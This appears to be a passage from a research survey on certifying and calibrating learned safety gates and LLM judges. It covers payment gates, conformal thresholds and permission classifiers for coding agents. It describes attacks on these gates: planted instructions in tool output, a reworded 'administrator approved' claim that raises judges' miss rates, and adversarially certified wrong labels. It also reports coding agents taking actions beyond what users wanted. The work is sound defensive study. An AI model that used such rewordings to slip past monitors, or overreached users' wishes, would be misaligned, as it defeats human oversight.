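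Robust networks also tend to be less accurate. One set of problems uses image classifiers that researchers trained to be certifiable. One of these networks was trained and certified for changes of up to 2 parts in 255 in each colour value. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, it classified 83.5 per cent of images correctly and was both correct and provably robust on 66.0 per cent. With changes of up to 8 parts in 255, these figures dropped to 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. Across six such networks, the verifier α,β-CROWN did not reach an answer within 1,000 seconds on 5 per cent of 60,000 problems, and on one network the proportion was 14 per cent.

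A gate is much easier to verify on payment records than on photographs, because a small photograph has 3,072 numbers and a payment record may have only a few. The competition's results are therefore fairly encouraging for gates that read short, structured records.

Verifiers can also give faulty answers. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 answers from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool in the competition, that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample. The winner had one. Anyone who relies on a verifier has to include it in the trusted base, the parts of the system that a proof assumes to work. The organisers hope eventually to require a proof with each claim that a property holds. The network that a tool verifies can also differ from the one that runs. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that verifiers may model the network with exact real numbers, while the trained network uses rounded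 ones. The verifier also works on a version of the network translated into a standard file format.

### Attacks on the payment gate

To be worthwhile, certification should make a gate harder to attack. Delattre and colleagues tested this with an adaptive attacker who knew the gate, the neighbourhood, the approval threshold and the policy, and searched within the budget for a record that the gate would allow and the policy forbade. The attack produced no false allows against the certified gate, but against the uncertified learned gate it produced them at rates of 1.7 per cent in finance, 4.3 per cent in operations security and 15.0 per cent in server monitoring.

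This is good evidence for certification, but the two gates approved actions at different rates. The certified gate allowed between 23 and 50 per cent of the cases that were safe throughout their neighbourhoods, and some of its advantage may come from refusing more. Some samples were also small. In the standard synthetic test, the certified gate allowed only 24 actions, so zero false allows is compatible with a true false-allow rate of up to 13.8 per cent.

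In a second experiment, the researchers changed the policy's threshold after training. The uncertified gate still agreed with the policy on 95 per cent of ordinary records, but the attacker's false-allow rate rose from 1.7 per cent without the change to 47.5 per cent with it. The certified gate's measured rate was again zero.

The certificate concerns only the gate, so it stays valid even if the policy changes, and it does not guarantee this second zero. Suppose a gate learned the correct sanctions limit of 0.52 and the policy's limit then dropped to 0.45. CAGE-Lip could still certify a score of 0.41, because h = 0.11 exceeds the budget. Yet the neighbourhood would include scores up to 0.51, and the new policy forbids everything above 0.45. The smoothed gate would avoid this error, since it approves scores only up to about 0.29 and their neighbourhoods end at 0.39. If the limit dropped to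 0.35, it too would certify payments that the policy might forbid.

The zero in the experiment is therefore probably due to the size of the change and to the certified gate being more conservative than necessary. A developer can't count on the same result after the next policy update.

### Filters for text

Many learned gates take text as input instead of short records, which makes them much harder to certify. Delattre and colleagues consider smoothing infeasible for a language model that classifies an agent's transcript. Transcripts have too many dimensions, words don't vary continuously, and a small change in wording can reverse the meaning. For example, "pay the invoice" and "don't pay the invoice" differ by one word, so a gate that was robust to one-word changes would treat them alike and be useless.

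One of the competition's benchmarks, safeNLP, avoids some of these difficulties by certifying only the last step of a text classifier. Its creators took sentences from two datasets, one of users asking a chatbot whether it is human and one of medical questions. They made variants of each sentence by altering letters, altering words or rephrasing it, and used an existing language model to convert each variant into 30 numbers. The smallest box containing all the variants of a sentence is that sentence's neighbourhood. A verifier then had to show that a small network, with 128 neurons in its hidden layer, put every point in the box in the right class. The creators suggest using such verified networks to screen what reaches a larger language model.

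Users type sentences, which a model converts into numbers, but the proof covers only the numerical inputs inside the box. A new paraphrase could land outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The box might also contain points that correspond to no sentence, or to sentences with a different meaning. The model that converts the sentences is much larger than the verified network, and the proof doesn't cover it.

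An earlier approach to prompt filters certifies the text itself. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar et al., 2023) proposes a procedure called erase-and-check to defend against attackers who disguise a harmful request by adding text to it. In the simplest case, the attacker adds at most d tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes) to the end of the request. The procedure runs a safety filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version.

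If the attacker adds no more than d tokens to a harmful request, one of the versions the procedure checks is the original request. If the filter flags the original, the procedure rejects the disguised prompt, whatever the attacker added. This proof doesn't require analysing the filter's internals, but the procedure needs up to d + 1 runs of the filter, and each run is another chance to reject a harmless prompt by mistake.

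The guarantee therefore depends on how the filter handles clean prompts. If it flags 90 of 100 harmful requests in their original form, the procedure is certain to reject those 90 after any attack of the permitted kind. There is no guarantee for the other 10, which the filter misses even without an attack. The certified detection rate is the filter's ordinary detection rate on the same requests, and measuring it requires people to label the requests and count how many of the harmful ones the filter flags.

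## The case for calibrating a fallible gate

If a filter's value depends on its detection rate on labelled cases, developers could try to guarantee that rate directly. Ray does this for rules that depend on meaning, such as the ban on emailing personal information to people who aren't on an approved list. A gate for such a rule is a fallible test, and Ray's guarantee limits how often it misses a violation. The guarantee counts misses against the true labels, whereas a robustness certificate compares the gate's decision only with its own decisions on nearby inputs. The developer needs a judge that scores every proposed action and a set of actions that people have labelled as violations. The method doesn't require a formula for the policy or a special kind of network.

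### Two error rates

The judge, often a language model, rates how likely an action is to break the policy, and the gate blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold. The miss rate is the share of violations that the gate allows, and the false-block rate is the share of compliant actions that it blocks. A higher threshold means fewer false blocks but more misses.

Suppose, in an invented example, that a judge gives emails one of three scores.

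| Score | Share of violations | Share of compliant emails |
|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 5% |
| Medium | 15% | 15% |
| Low | 5% | 80% |

A gate that blocks only high-scoring emails misses 20 per cent of violations and wrongly blocks 5 per cent of compliant emails. If it also blocks medium-scoring emails, it misses 5 per cent of violations and wrongly blocks 20 per cent of compliant emails. A developer who can tolerate a miss rate of 10 per cent should block all the high-scoring emails and a random two-thirds of the medium-scoring ones, which wrongly blocks 15 per cent of compliant emails.

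No other rule based on these scores can do better. Among high scores, the gate catches 16 percentage points of violations for each point of compliant emails it blocks. Among medium scores it catches one point, and among low scores a sixteenth of a point. The gate therefore blocks the fewest compliant emails at any given miss rate if it blocks the groups in that order, stopping partway through a group if necessary. In general, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which also underlies randomized smoothing, the best test ranks cases by how much more likely their evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. The lowest false-block rates for each tolerated miss rate form a curve that Ray calls the frontier.

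A wrapper that adds further logic to a mediocre judge's score cannot beat the frontier if it uses only that score. Any such wrapper blocks some fraction of the high scores, of the medium ones and of the low ones, and the frontier already accounts for every combination of those fractions.

A second judge that reads the email itself might do better, because the email contains information that the score leaves out. Ray demonstrated the value of extra information with 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, the instruction for one call came from the user and the instruction for the other came from untrusted tool output. A judge that read only the call could do no better than chance. Given the context, a model with 7 billion parameters ranked the unauthorised call as riskier in 116 pairs. A model with 3 billion did so in 15 pairs and scored the other 108 as ties, and one with half a billion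 scored every pair as a tie. Extra information lowers the best achievable error rates, but a particular judge may not use it.

### Setting the threshold

A developer would need to know how the judge scores all violations and all compliant actions to find the frontier exactly, but has only a sample of them. Conformal calibration is a statistical method for choosing a threshold from a sample, and its guarantee holds for any distribution of scores.

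Let s₁, …, sₙ be the judge's scores for n labelled violations, and let α be the miss rate the developer will tolerate. Calculate

k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋,

which is α(n + 1) rounded down, and block every action that scores at or above the k-th smallest of the n scores.

Now consider a new violation. The gate misses it only if its score is below the k-th smallest. In that case at most k − 1 of the labelled violations score as low as it does, so it is among the k lowest of all n + 1 violations. If the violations are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new one is no more likely than any other to be in that position. Therefore

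P(miss) ≤ k/(n + 1) ≤ α.

Violations drawn independently from the same source are exchangeable if the developer fixed the judge before looking at the labelled set. Ray's algorithm uses the same k and threshold, and *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) gives the same lemma for learned safety filters.

For a target of 1 per cent, k reaches 1 only when n, the number of labelled violations, is at least 99. When n is 98, k is 0, so no threshold is justified and the procedure blocks everything. This satisfies the guarantee trivially, and Ray labels such results vacuous.

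Even 99 violations is uncomfortably few, because the threshold is then the lowest score among them. One harmless email mislabelled as a violation could lower the threshold so far that the gate would block almost everything. With 999 violations, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score, so a single labelling mistake matters much less.

The 1 per cent is also an average over possible calibration sets, and a developer has only one. With 99 violations and no tied scores, the gate's true miss rate has a 37 per cent chance (0.99⁹⁹) of being above 1 per cent and a 14 per cent chance of being above 2 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that this gate misses at most 1 per cent, the developer would need 299 violations. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) traces such sample-size requirements to earlier work on Neyman–Pearson classification.

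Long tasks need even more data. If an agent takes up to H steps, a violation could get through at any of them, so Ray divides the tolerated risk for the whole task by H. A 10 per cent limit over 20 steps allows a miss rate of 0.5 per cent per step, and calibrating to that rate takes at least 199 labelled violations. In a simulation of 20-step tasks that met all the assumptions, violations occurred in 9.5 per cent of tasks under a 10 per cent limit. Ray also shows how to calibrate on whole tasks, which removes the division by H but requires labelled tasks that resemble future ones. With either method, the labelled data could stop resembling future cases if blocking an action changes what the agent proposes next.

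### Which rate does the guarantee limit?

Some calibrated gates limit a different rate. *CORA* (2026), which calibrates a gate for agents that operate phone apps, limits the share of all proposed actions that are both harmful and carried out. If only one proposed action in 200 is harmful, a gate could meet a 1 per cent target without blocking anything. *CORA* presents the target as a limit on the harmful share of the actions an agent carries out on its own, but its formula also counts blocked actions in the denominator. If the gate blocked half of all proposals, up to 2 per cent of the actions carried out could be harmful under the same 1 per cent target.

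*ConformalGuard* (2026) calibrates on legitimate examples instead of violations, so it limits false blocks. Legitimate examples are usually much easier to collect. But a gate calibrated this way could miss most violations and still meet its guarantee, so a developer who cares mainly about safety needs Ray's version.

### Twenty-three judges

Ray tested the method on 23 judges, including open models, commercial models and dedicated safety classifiers. The test cases came from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks that plant instructions in an agent's data. They were 97 user requests, which counted as compliant, and 35 attacker goals, which counted as violations. The judges read only the text of each instruction, without the history or tool calls that a real gate might have.

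The first measure was AUC, the probability that a judge scores a random violation above a random compliant request. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The judges scored between 0.660 and 0.858. Gemma-2-9B, a small open model that Ray had chosen in advance as the reference, scored 0.813, and after correction for multiple comparisons no judge scored significantly higher. But the test could typically detect only differences of about 0.10 or more, so this result doesn't show that the judges are equally good.

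Ray then split the cases in half at random 500 times, calibrating each judge on one half and testing it on the other. Each half had only 17 or 18 violations, and calibrating to a target miss rate of 5 per cent requires at least 19. All 23 gates therefore blocked everything at that target.

At a target of 10 per cent, k is 1, so the gate blocks everything that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring violation. With Gemma as the judge, the gate missed 1 per cent of violations and blocked 78 per cent of legitimate requests. The formula alone predicts a miss rate of about 5 per cent. The observed rate was probably lower because the judges give whole-number scores out of 100, and several violations may have tied for the lowest.

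Across four targets for each of the 23 judges, the observed miss rate was always within the target. In 24 of these 92 cases, the gate had blocked everything. In another 26, the upper confidence limit was also within the target, and in the remaining 42 there was too little data to be sure that the true miss rate was. This is a useful check on the procedure, but both halves of the data came from one benchmark, so it could not test what happens when real violations differ from the labelled ones.

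The heavy blocking reflects both the small sample and the judges' difficulty with these cases. On a separate set of 60 tool calls that Ray wrote, with a 10 per cent target, a 3-billion-parameter judge blocked 58 per cent of compliant actions and a 7-billion-parameter judge blocked only 3 per cent. Llama Guard 3, Meta's ready-made safety classifier, missed 15 per cent of violations on that set and 46 per cent on AgentDojo. It wrongly blocked about 10 per cent of compliant actions on both. A miss rate measured on one kind of violation is therefore weak evidence of the miss rate on another.

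The labels may also be part of the problem, and the guarantee can be no better than the labels behind it. AgentDojo's labels depend on who gave an instruction, while the judges rated how risky it appeared, and some of the attackers' goals look harmless on their own. Judges from seven vendors agreed with one another more than with the labels. Ray did not have people relabel the cases, so the cause of the disagreement remains uncertain.

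### What an average leaves out

We can't tell from a 1 per cent miss rate whether the gate will catch a particular email. Suppose that 1 per cent of violations are photographs of passports and that the judge can't read photographs. The gate could let through every passport and catch every other violation, and its miss rate would be 1 per cent. An attacker who discovered this could send only photographs of passports, and the gate would miss them all.

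The guarantee can also fail without an attacker. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a filter that compares texts for similarity. At the chosen threshold, the filter had raised no alerts on 192 legitimate replies from each of two language models. When the wording of the requests and the format of the source documents changed, it flagged 15 of 192 legitimate replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other. These errors are false alarms rather than misses, but they show that a calibrated rate can stop applying when the inputs change.

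Ray added a short statement to each of the 35 AgentDojo violations, claiming that an administrator had already approved the action. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, this raised the miss rates of eight of the 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. Gemma's rose from 23 to 80 per cent. The changes for the other three judges, including two Claude models, were small enough to be chance. Calibration didn't prevent this. On the set of 60 tool calls, a judge calibrated to a 10 per cent target missed about 4 per cent of unaltered violations, but 89 per cent after the most effective rewording.

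Ray's theory includes a correction for such attacks. Let η be the most that an attacker with a given budget (a maximum number of added words, for example) can raise the miss rate at any threshold. Over H steps, the risk of a violation is then at most the original limit plus Hη. If η is small enough, the developer can restore the original limit by calibrating to a stricter target. In the experiment, the attacks raised the miss rate far too much for this to help with a target of 10 per cent. The correction also needs a proven upper bound on η, and testing particular rewordings gives only a lower bound. Ray lists proving an upper bound for changes in wording as an open problem.

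A robustness certificate holds even for an input that an attacker has chosen from the neighbourhood, which is a worst-case guarantee that calibration lacks. But it can't detect that the payment gate with a sanctions limit of 0.58 is faulty. If a calibration set included forbidden sanctions payments with scores between 0.52 and 0.58, they would count as errors by that gate and make its threshold more cautious.

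A developer could reasonably want both a robustness certificate and a calibration guarantee for a gate that reads a few numbers. A useful robustness certificate is usually unattainable for a gate that reads emails, so calibration may be the only one of the two available.

### Permission classifiers in use

Two large developers have published error rates for classifiers that approve or block the actions of coding agents. They measured these rates on test sets, without conformal guarantees. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes the two-stage classifier in the company's coding agent. The fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. The slower second stage reasons about whatever the first stage flagged. Anthropic reported error rates for the first stage alone and for the full system.

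| Test set | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks on 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95 per cent of the false blocks but more than doubles the miss rate on real cases. Anthropic accepts this trade because it designed the system mainly for people who would otherwise turn off permission checks. It advises against replacing careful human review with the classifier on high-stakes infrastructure. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The 17 per cent miss rate is uncertain because it comes from a sample of 52, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

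The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and removes tool output because attackers can plant instructions there. The classifier did worse on the real cases when it could also read this text. This is compatible with the Neyman–Pearson result, which is about a classifier that makes the best possible use of its information.

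*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Most of the agent's actions stay inside a sandbox and need no review. When an action would cross the sandbox's boundary, a separate reviewer agent decides whether to approve it. The reviewer approved 99.1 per cent of a sample of real requests that users had approved. Users often approve prompts without reading them closely, so the reviewer may have been right to refuse some of the remaining 0.9 per cent.

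On synthetic tests, the reviewer missed 9.7 per cent of actions that exceeded the user's wishes and 0.7 per cent of planted-instruction attacks of the main kinds. Adding destructive deletions and data tampering to the attack test raised the miss rate to 9.8 per cent, although Trębacz and colleagues considered many of the additional misses too minor to block. They do not expect systems of this kind to provide deterministic guarantees.

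*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test of Anthropic's system on deliberately ambiguous cases, found a considerably higher miss rate than the company had reported.

The choice of violations used for calibration also matters. In Anthropic's own figures, the same classifier's miss rate was about three times as high on real overreaching actions as on synthetic leaks, so a threshold calibrated on the leaks would carry no guarantee for the real actions. Calibrating on real actions would be better, but they are scarce, because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to notice and label it. With 52 of them, the lowest miss rate that conformal calibration could guarantee without blocking everything is 1 in 53, or about 1.9 per cent.

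## Valid certificates on wrong decisions

A robustness certificate, unlike a calibrated threshold, uses no labels. It holds for the policy only if the policy allows every record in the neighbourhood that the gate allows. Experiments on payment gates and image classifiers show how often this condition fails, and in simple cases a developer can correct for the failure.

### A wrong approval with a valid proof

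For payments scored by a sanctions screen, the policy allows scores up to 0.52. Suppose training gave the gate a limit of 0.65 (an invented number), so that h(x) = 0.65 − x. The Lipschitz constant L is 1 and the budget ε is 0.10, so the gate issues a certificate whenever h(x) is above 0.10.

At a score of 0.54, h is 0.11, and the gate certifies its approval. The certificate is correct because the highest score in the neighbourhood is 0.64, where h is still 0.01, so the gate would allow the payment at every score from 0.54 to 0.64. But the policy forbids the payment at 0.54, so the gate's decision is wrong for the record it received. In the earlier example, with a sanctions limit of 0.58, the policy allowed the payment on the observed record and forbade it only on some nearby ones.

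| Observed score | Learned gate | Policy at the observed score | Policy in the neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.42 | Certifies | Allows | Allows everywhere |
| Above 0.42, up to 0.52 | Certifies | Allows | Forbids part of it |
| Above 0.52, below 0.55 | Certifies | Forbids | Forbids part of it |
| 0.55 and above | Does not certify | Forbids | Forbids part or all of it |

The certificates at 0.40, 0.50 and 0.54 are all valid and prove the same kind of fact about the gate. Only someone who knows the policy's limit can tell that the first approval is right and the other two are wrong.

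### Correcting for a known error

Let g(x) be the policy's signed margin at score x. If the policy allows the payment, g(x) is the distance to the nearest forbidden score. If the policy forbids it, g(x) is minus the distance to the nearest allowed score. In this example, g(x) = 0.52 − x. The gate overestimates this margin by 0.13 at every score, so it fails Delattre and colleagues' fidelity condition.

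A developer who knew the size of the error could allow for it. Suppose that

h(x) ≤ g(x) + η

for every record x, and that the gate approves a payment only if h(x) > Lε + η, where it previously required h(x) > Lε. Take any x′ within distance ε of the observed record x. Because h can fall by at most Lε over that distance,

h(x′) ≥ h(x) − Lε > η.

The assumption about η then gives

g(x′) ≥ h(x′) − η > 0,

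so the policy allows the payment at x′. Since x′ could be any record in the neighbourhood, the approval is policy-certified, even though the gate is a learned one with the wrong limit.

In the example η is 0.13, so h(x) must be above 0.23, which means that x must be below 0.42. That is exactly where CAGE-Exact would put the cut-off by running the written rule. (The strict inequality excludes 0.42 itself, which the written rule would accept.)

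With L = 1, this correction means certifying the gate for a budget of 0.23 to get a policy guarantee for a budget of 0.10. Not every budget above 0.10 is large enough. For example, a budget of 0.15 would give a cut-off of 0.50, and a payment at 0.49 would still have forbidden scores within 0.10 of it.

The correction works this well because the gate makes the same error at every score. Suppose the gate had also learned the right limit, 0.60, for credit-check scores. If labels were always reliable, the written rule would approve those payments up to 0.50. The corrected gate would approve them only up to 0.37, because the correction subtracts 0.13 for an error the gate doesn't make on credit-check scores.

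### Why the bound must hold everywhere

The proof applies the bound on η at x′, which could be any record near the observed one. The bound must therefore hold under every label at every record within ε of any record the gate might receive, so bounding the typical or average error is not enough.

Suppose one payment in a hundred has a score from a fraud report. For these scores, the policy's limit is 0.30 and the gate's is 0.55, so the gate overestimates the margin by 0.25. It overestimates the margin by 0.13 on the rest, so its average overestimate is 0.131. A developer who set η to 0.13 would approve fraud-report scores below 0.32. Some of these scores exceed the policy's limit of 0.30, and every approved score above 0.20 has forbidden scores in its neighbourhood.

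The proof works under a slightly weaker assumption, that the policy allows every record on which h is above η. The smallest η that satisfies this is the highest value of h on any forbidden record. This is useful when nobody has written the policy down, because a labelled case shows whether an action was allowed but not how close it was to the limit. One forbidden record with h = 0.20 proves that η must be at least 0.20. More labelled cases can raise this lower bound, but they can't prove that no forbidden record has a higher value, so finding an upper bound on η requires other methods.

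The correction can also make the gate refuse more records. If the gate's learned margins are small, few records may have h above Lε, and fewer still above Lε + η. If some forbidden record has h as high as the highest value among permitted records, the corrected gate will refuse everything.

### How often the certified gates were wrong

Delattre and colleagues measure how often their learned gates' certified approvals are wrong, rather than subtracting an allowance of this kind. In most of their experiments they had a written policy to compare with, so they could check the whole neighbourhood of every approval.

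In the test on 10,000 IEEE-CIS records, 8.2 per cent of the Lipschitz gate's certified approvals were wrong, yet the gate approved only about 1.5 per cent of the 6,032 records that any sound gate would have to refuse. The rates differ because the gate approved few records in total, so even 1.5 per cent of the 6,032 made up a noticeable share of its approvals. An uncertified learned gate approved 99.3 per cent of the 6,032, so certification removed almost all of these errors. No certificate about the gate could remove the rest, because the gate had learned the wrong boundary.

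This result is easy to miss because Delattre and colleagues' summary of five settings reports no wrong certified approvals, but its IEEE-CIS result is for the smoothed gate. The Lipschitz gate made no such errors in the two settings where the summary includes it, so misfit is not inevitable. It depends on the task and on how training went.

The share of certified approvals that are wrong can also depend on a single setting. In some experiments the researchers multiplied the numerical fields by a constant before passing them to the network, so that it could respond more sharply to small differences. They raised L by the same factor, which kept the certificates equally valid. In one run with a factor of 2, 10 per cent of the certified approvals were wrong. With a factor of 6, chosen on one half of the data and tested on the other, none were wrong.

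### Better verifiers can expose more errors

In the operations-security task, complete verification certified approvals that the policy forbade, at a rate of 0.85 per cent. The Lipschitz test certified no such approvals on the same gate, even though it is a less exact method.

Dividing the faulty gate by three, for example, gives h(x) = (0.65 − x)/3, which still allows payments up to 0.65. Its true slope is now one-third, but if the developer can prove only that the slope is at most 1, the Lipschitz test requires h(x) > 0.10, which means x < 0.35. The neighbourhoods of these scores all end below 0.45, so every certified approval is right. A complete verifier checks the gate itself, and h stays positive throughout the neighbourhood of every score below 0.55. It therefore certifies approvals for all these scores, including the wrong approvals between 0.42 and 0.55.

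Delattre and colleagues derive a general formula for this. Their Lipschitz gate approves an action when the policy's margin is larger than

ε + (slack from overstating the slope) − (the gate's overestimate of the margin).

For the divided gate, the slack is 0.20 and the overestimate is 0.13, so the policy's margin must be above 0.17, which again gives a cut-off of 0.35. The test's slack unintentionally served as an η. A complete verifier removes the slack but not the overestimate.

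Finding no false allows under a loose test is therefore weak evidence that the gate fits the policy, because the slack may simply be larger than the error. In the operations task, complete verification raised robust-safe coverage from 37 to 100 per cent, which many developers would consider worth a small number of false allows. But a faster or more exact verifier could introduce false allows into a system that had shown none, even if the gate stays the same. A developer who upgrades the verifier should measure the false-allow rate again. Allowing for η explicitly is safer than relying on the old verifier's slack.

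The errors appeared only in the operations task, whose rule combines several fields. In finance and server monitoring, complete verification increased coverage without any measured errors of this kind.

### A hundred input fields

The misfit between a gate and its policy can grow quickly when the gate reads many fields. Delattre and colleagues varied the number of numerical fields in synthetic records. With up to 50 fields, the smoothed gate matched the policy on at least 97.4 per cent of the observed records, and none of its certified approvals were wrong. With 100 fields, it still matched the policy on 92.1 per cent of the observed records, but 23 per cent of its certified approvals were wrong.

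The second figure can be much larger than the 7.9 per cent disagreement because it counts only certified approvals and judges each one over its whole neighbourhood. Still, the accuracy alone gave little reason to expect that nearly a quarter of the certified approvals were unsafe.

The researchers suggest giving the gate only the fields that matter. They tested this with a policy that depended on five fields, adding irrelevant fields to bring each record to 100. A gate that read all 100 fields agreed with the policy on 74.2 per cent of records, while one that read only the five relevant fields agreed on 98.3 per cent. Training the 100-field gate on noisy records, like those it receives during smoothing, raised its agreement to 86.7 per cent.

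This is good evidence that fewer inputs improve agreement, but it doesn't show that they would have fixed the 23 per cent error rate. In this second experiment, the gate that read all 100 fields was wrong on only 1.7 per cent of its certified approvals, which left little room for improvement. Yet it disagreed with the policy far more often than the gate with the 23 per cent error rate. The two experiments used different tasks, but together they suggest that overall agreement is a poor guide to how often certified approvals are wrong. A gate that wrongly refuses many actions has low agreement but may still make few wrong approvals.

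Choosing the right five fields also requires knowing what the policy depends on, which is hard when no one has written it down. A gate that learned which fields to use kept between 8 and 25 of them, agreed with the policy on at least 91.7 per cent of records, and had no wrong certified approvals.

### Fraud without a written rule

When no one can write the policy as code, there is no exact rule to check a neighbourhood against. Delattre and colleagues tested such a case by treating the fraud labels in IEEE-CIS as the policy. The underlying gate was weak, with an AUC of about 0.72. They let an attacker alter records within the budget and measured how much of the fraud each gate approved.

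| Gate | Legitimate transactions certified | Fraud approved under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz | 72% | 41% |
| Smoothed | 40% | 4.4% |
| Uncertified, set to be about as useful | n/a | about 48% |

One can read these results as a success for certification. In a related test on 3,000 transactions, 68 of them fraudulent, a certified gate handled 37 per cent of the traffic without human review. Under attack, it approved 4.4 per cent of the fraud, while an uncertified gate that handled the same volume approved 53.2 per cent. Certification reduced approved fraud by a factor of about twelve without reducing the volume handled, and it did not require anyone to define fraud.

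But every fraud that the certified gates approved had a valid certificate. The certificate proved only that the gate would also have approved slightly different versions of the same fraud. The Lipschitz gate approved almost as much fraud as the uncertified gate. The smoothed gate did much better, but it had the same kind of guarantee for the same budget, so the guarantee can't explain the difference. The smoothed gate also used a different network and approved far fewer legitimate transactions. A developer would have to test a gate on labelled fraud to find out which of these results to expect.

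The two readings are compatible. The smoothed gate's low rate is a useful finding, but it is only a test score. A rate of 4.4 per cent is three of the 68 frauds, and with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 12 per cent. The true rate could also change when fraudsters change their methods, and the certificates would still be valid.

A correction with η is unlikely to turn this into a policy guarantee. Two transactions with identical records can have different labels, because a thief can buy what the cardholder might have bought. The gate has to give both the same value of h, so η must be at least that value, and the corrected gate would then refuse the legitimate transaction along with the fraud. If fraud resembles the most ordinary purchases, the gate would approve hardly any payments. A stronger verifier wouldn't help, because the record doesn't contain the information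 that distinguishes the two transactions. Delattre and colleagues present the experiment as a stress test of fidelity and don't claim to have certified the policy.

### When the right answer changes inside the ball

Image researchers had already documented both kinds of wrong certificate. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* describes a classifier that is right about the original image but wrong about others in the certified neighbourhood. The payment gate has the same problem at a score of 0.50.

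The classifier reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. Its developers had proved that, for 87 per cent of the test images, it would give the correct digit even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes this large can turn one digit into another. The researchers altered 100 images automatically by finding a similar training image of a different digit, aligning the two, and shifting the original's pixel values towards it within the limit. They also edited 50 images by hand.

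Forty people then classified a mix of altered and unaltered digits. At least 70 per cent of them agreed on a new digit for 37 per cent of the automatically altered images and 88 per cent of the hand-edited ones. The classifier, which mostly kept its original answers, agreed with the people on 63 per cent of the automatically altered images and 12 per cent of the hand-edited ones.

The usual measure of certified accuracy misses this error because it compares every answer in the neighbourhood with the label of the original image. Under that measure, a classifier is correct if it still answers "3" after someone has turned the image into a "5". Training for a high score can therefore teach a classifier to ignore changes that matter. On automatically altered images for which people changed their answer, an undefended classifier agreed with them 51 per cent of the time, while five classifiers designed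 to resist small changes agreed between 8 and 27 per cent.

The researchers explain that such a classifier can still do well on ordinary tests because MNIST digits are centred and tidy, and few are borderline cases that would penalise a classifier for being too insensitive. A payment gate could go wrong in the same way. If no training record has a sanctions score between 0.52 and 0.65, a limit of 0.65 fits the data as well as the correct limit.

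The researchers prove that finding a distance measure that avoids this problem, one under which the right answer never changes within a neighbourhood, is as hard as the original task. If a measure always placed images of the same digit closer to each other than to images of any other digit, one labelled example of each digit would be enough to classify every image, by finding the nearest example. Having such a measure for a policy that no one can write down would amount to having the policy.

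Unlike the digit classifier, a payment gate can refuse when the right answer changes within the neighbourhood, as CAGE-Exact does. But a learned gate refuses only if the limit it has learned is also in or near the neighbourhood.

### Large certificates for misclassified images

An attacker can also make a classifier wrong about the observed image itself and still obtain a certificate, as in the payment example at 0.54. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) shows how to do this. Most attacks make the smallest change that causes an error, so the altered image ends up close to the classifier's boundary, where it is unlikely to get a certificate. The researchers instead made large changes that people would hardly notice. They kept each change smooth, limited the overall colour shift, and altered the red, green and blue values by similar amounts, so the changes mainly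 lightened or darkened parts of the picture.

The attack on randomized smoothing searched for changes to an image that made the classifier choose the same wrong label on hundreds of noisy copies. A smoothing certificate depends on how consistently the classifier labels noisy copies, so the search optimised for a large certificate as well as a wrong label. In one case, the classifier labelled a black swan as a hook and issued a large certificate.

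The table gives the average certified radius for ordinary and attacked images. ImageNet's photographs are larger than CIFAR-10's.

| Images | Noise σ | Ordinary | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

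Ghiasi and colleagues write that the attacked images had larger radii on average, which is true for CIFAR-10 but not for ImageNet at the two higher noise levels. To save computing time, they tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels on ImageNet, and a fuller search might have found larger radii.

They also attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers that use a different method, which calculates bounds on each layer's output. For changes of up to 8 parts in 255 in each colour value, about 33 per cent of the attacked images received a certificate for a wrong label, while only about 28 per cent of ordinary images received one for the right label. For changes of up to 2 parts in 255, the paper's table implies a success rate of 46 to 50 per cent, but its text gives roughly 15 per cent, so that result is hard to use.

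A larger certified radius is therefore not a sign that the answer is more likely to be right, at least when someone is attacking the classifier. A correction like η would not have protected these classifiers either. With the lowest noise level on CIFAR-10, nearly all the attacked images had radii close to 0.22, and a cut-off high enough to exclude them would also have excluded most ordinary images.

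The certificates correctly guaranteed that no small change would alter the label, but the attackers had made a large one. This attack differs from sending a gate a fabricated record. A person would still recognize the swan in the altered picture, so the classifier is at fault. If someone replaces a true sanctions score of 0.70 with 0.20, both the gate and the written rule approve the payment, and the fault lies with the data. The attack may also be harder to repeat on a payment gate, because a large change is much harder to hide in a record with only a few fields.

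### Is a robust classifier a secure one?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure. A certified label can still be wrong. In the extreme case, a classifier that gives every input the same answer is perfectly robust even though it has learned nothing. Likewise, a gate that approved every payment would qualify for a certificate on every record, whatever the perturbation budget.

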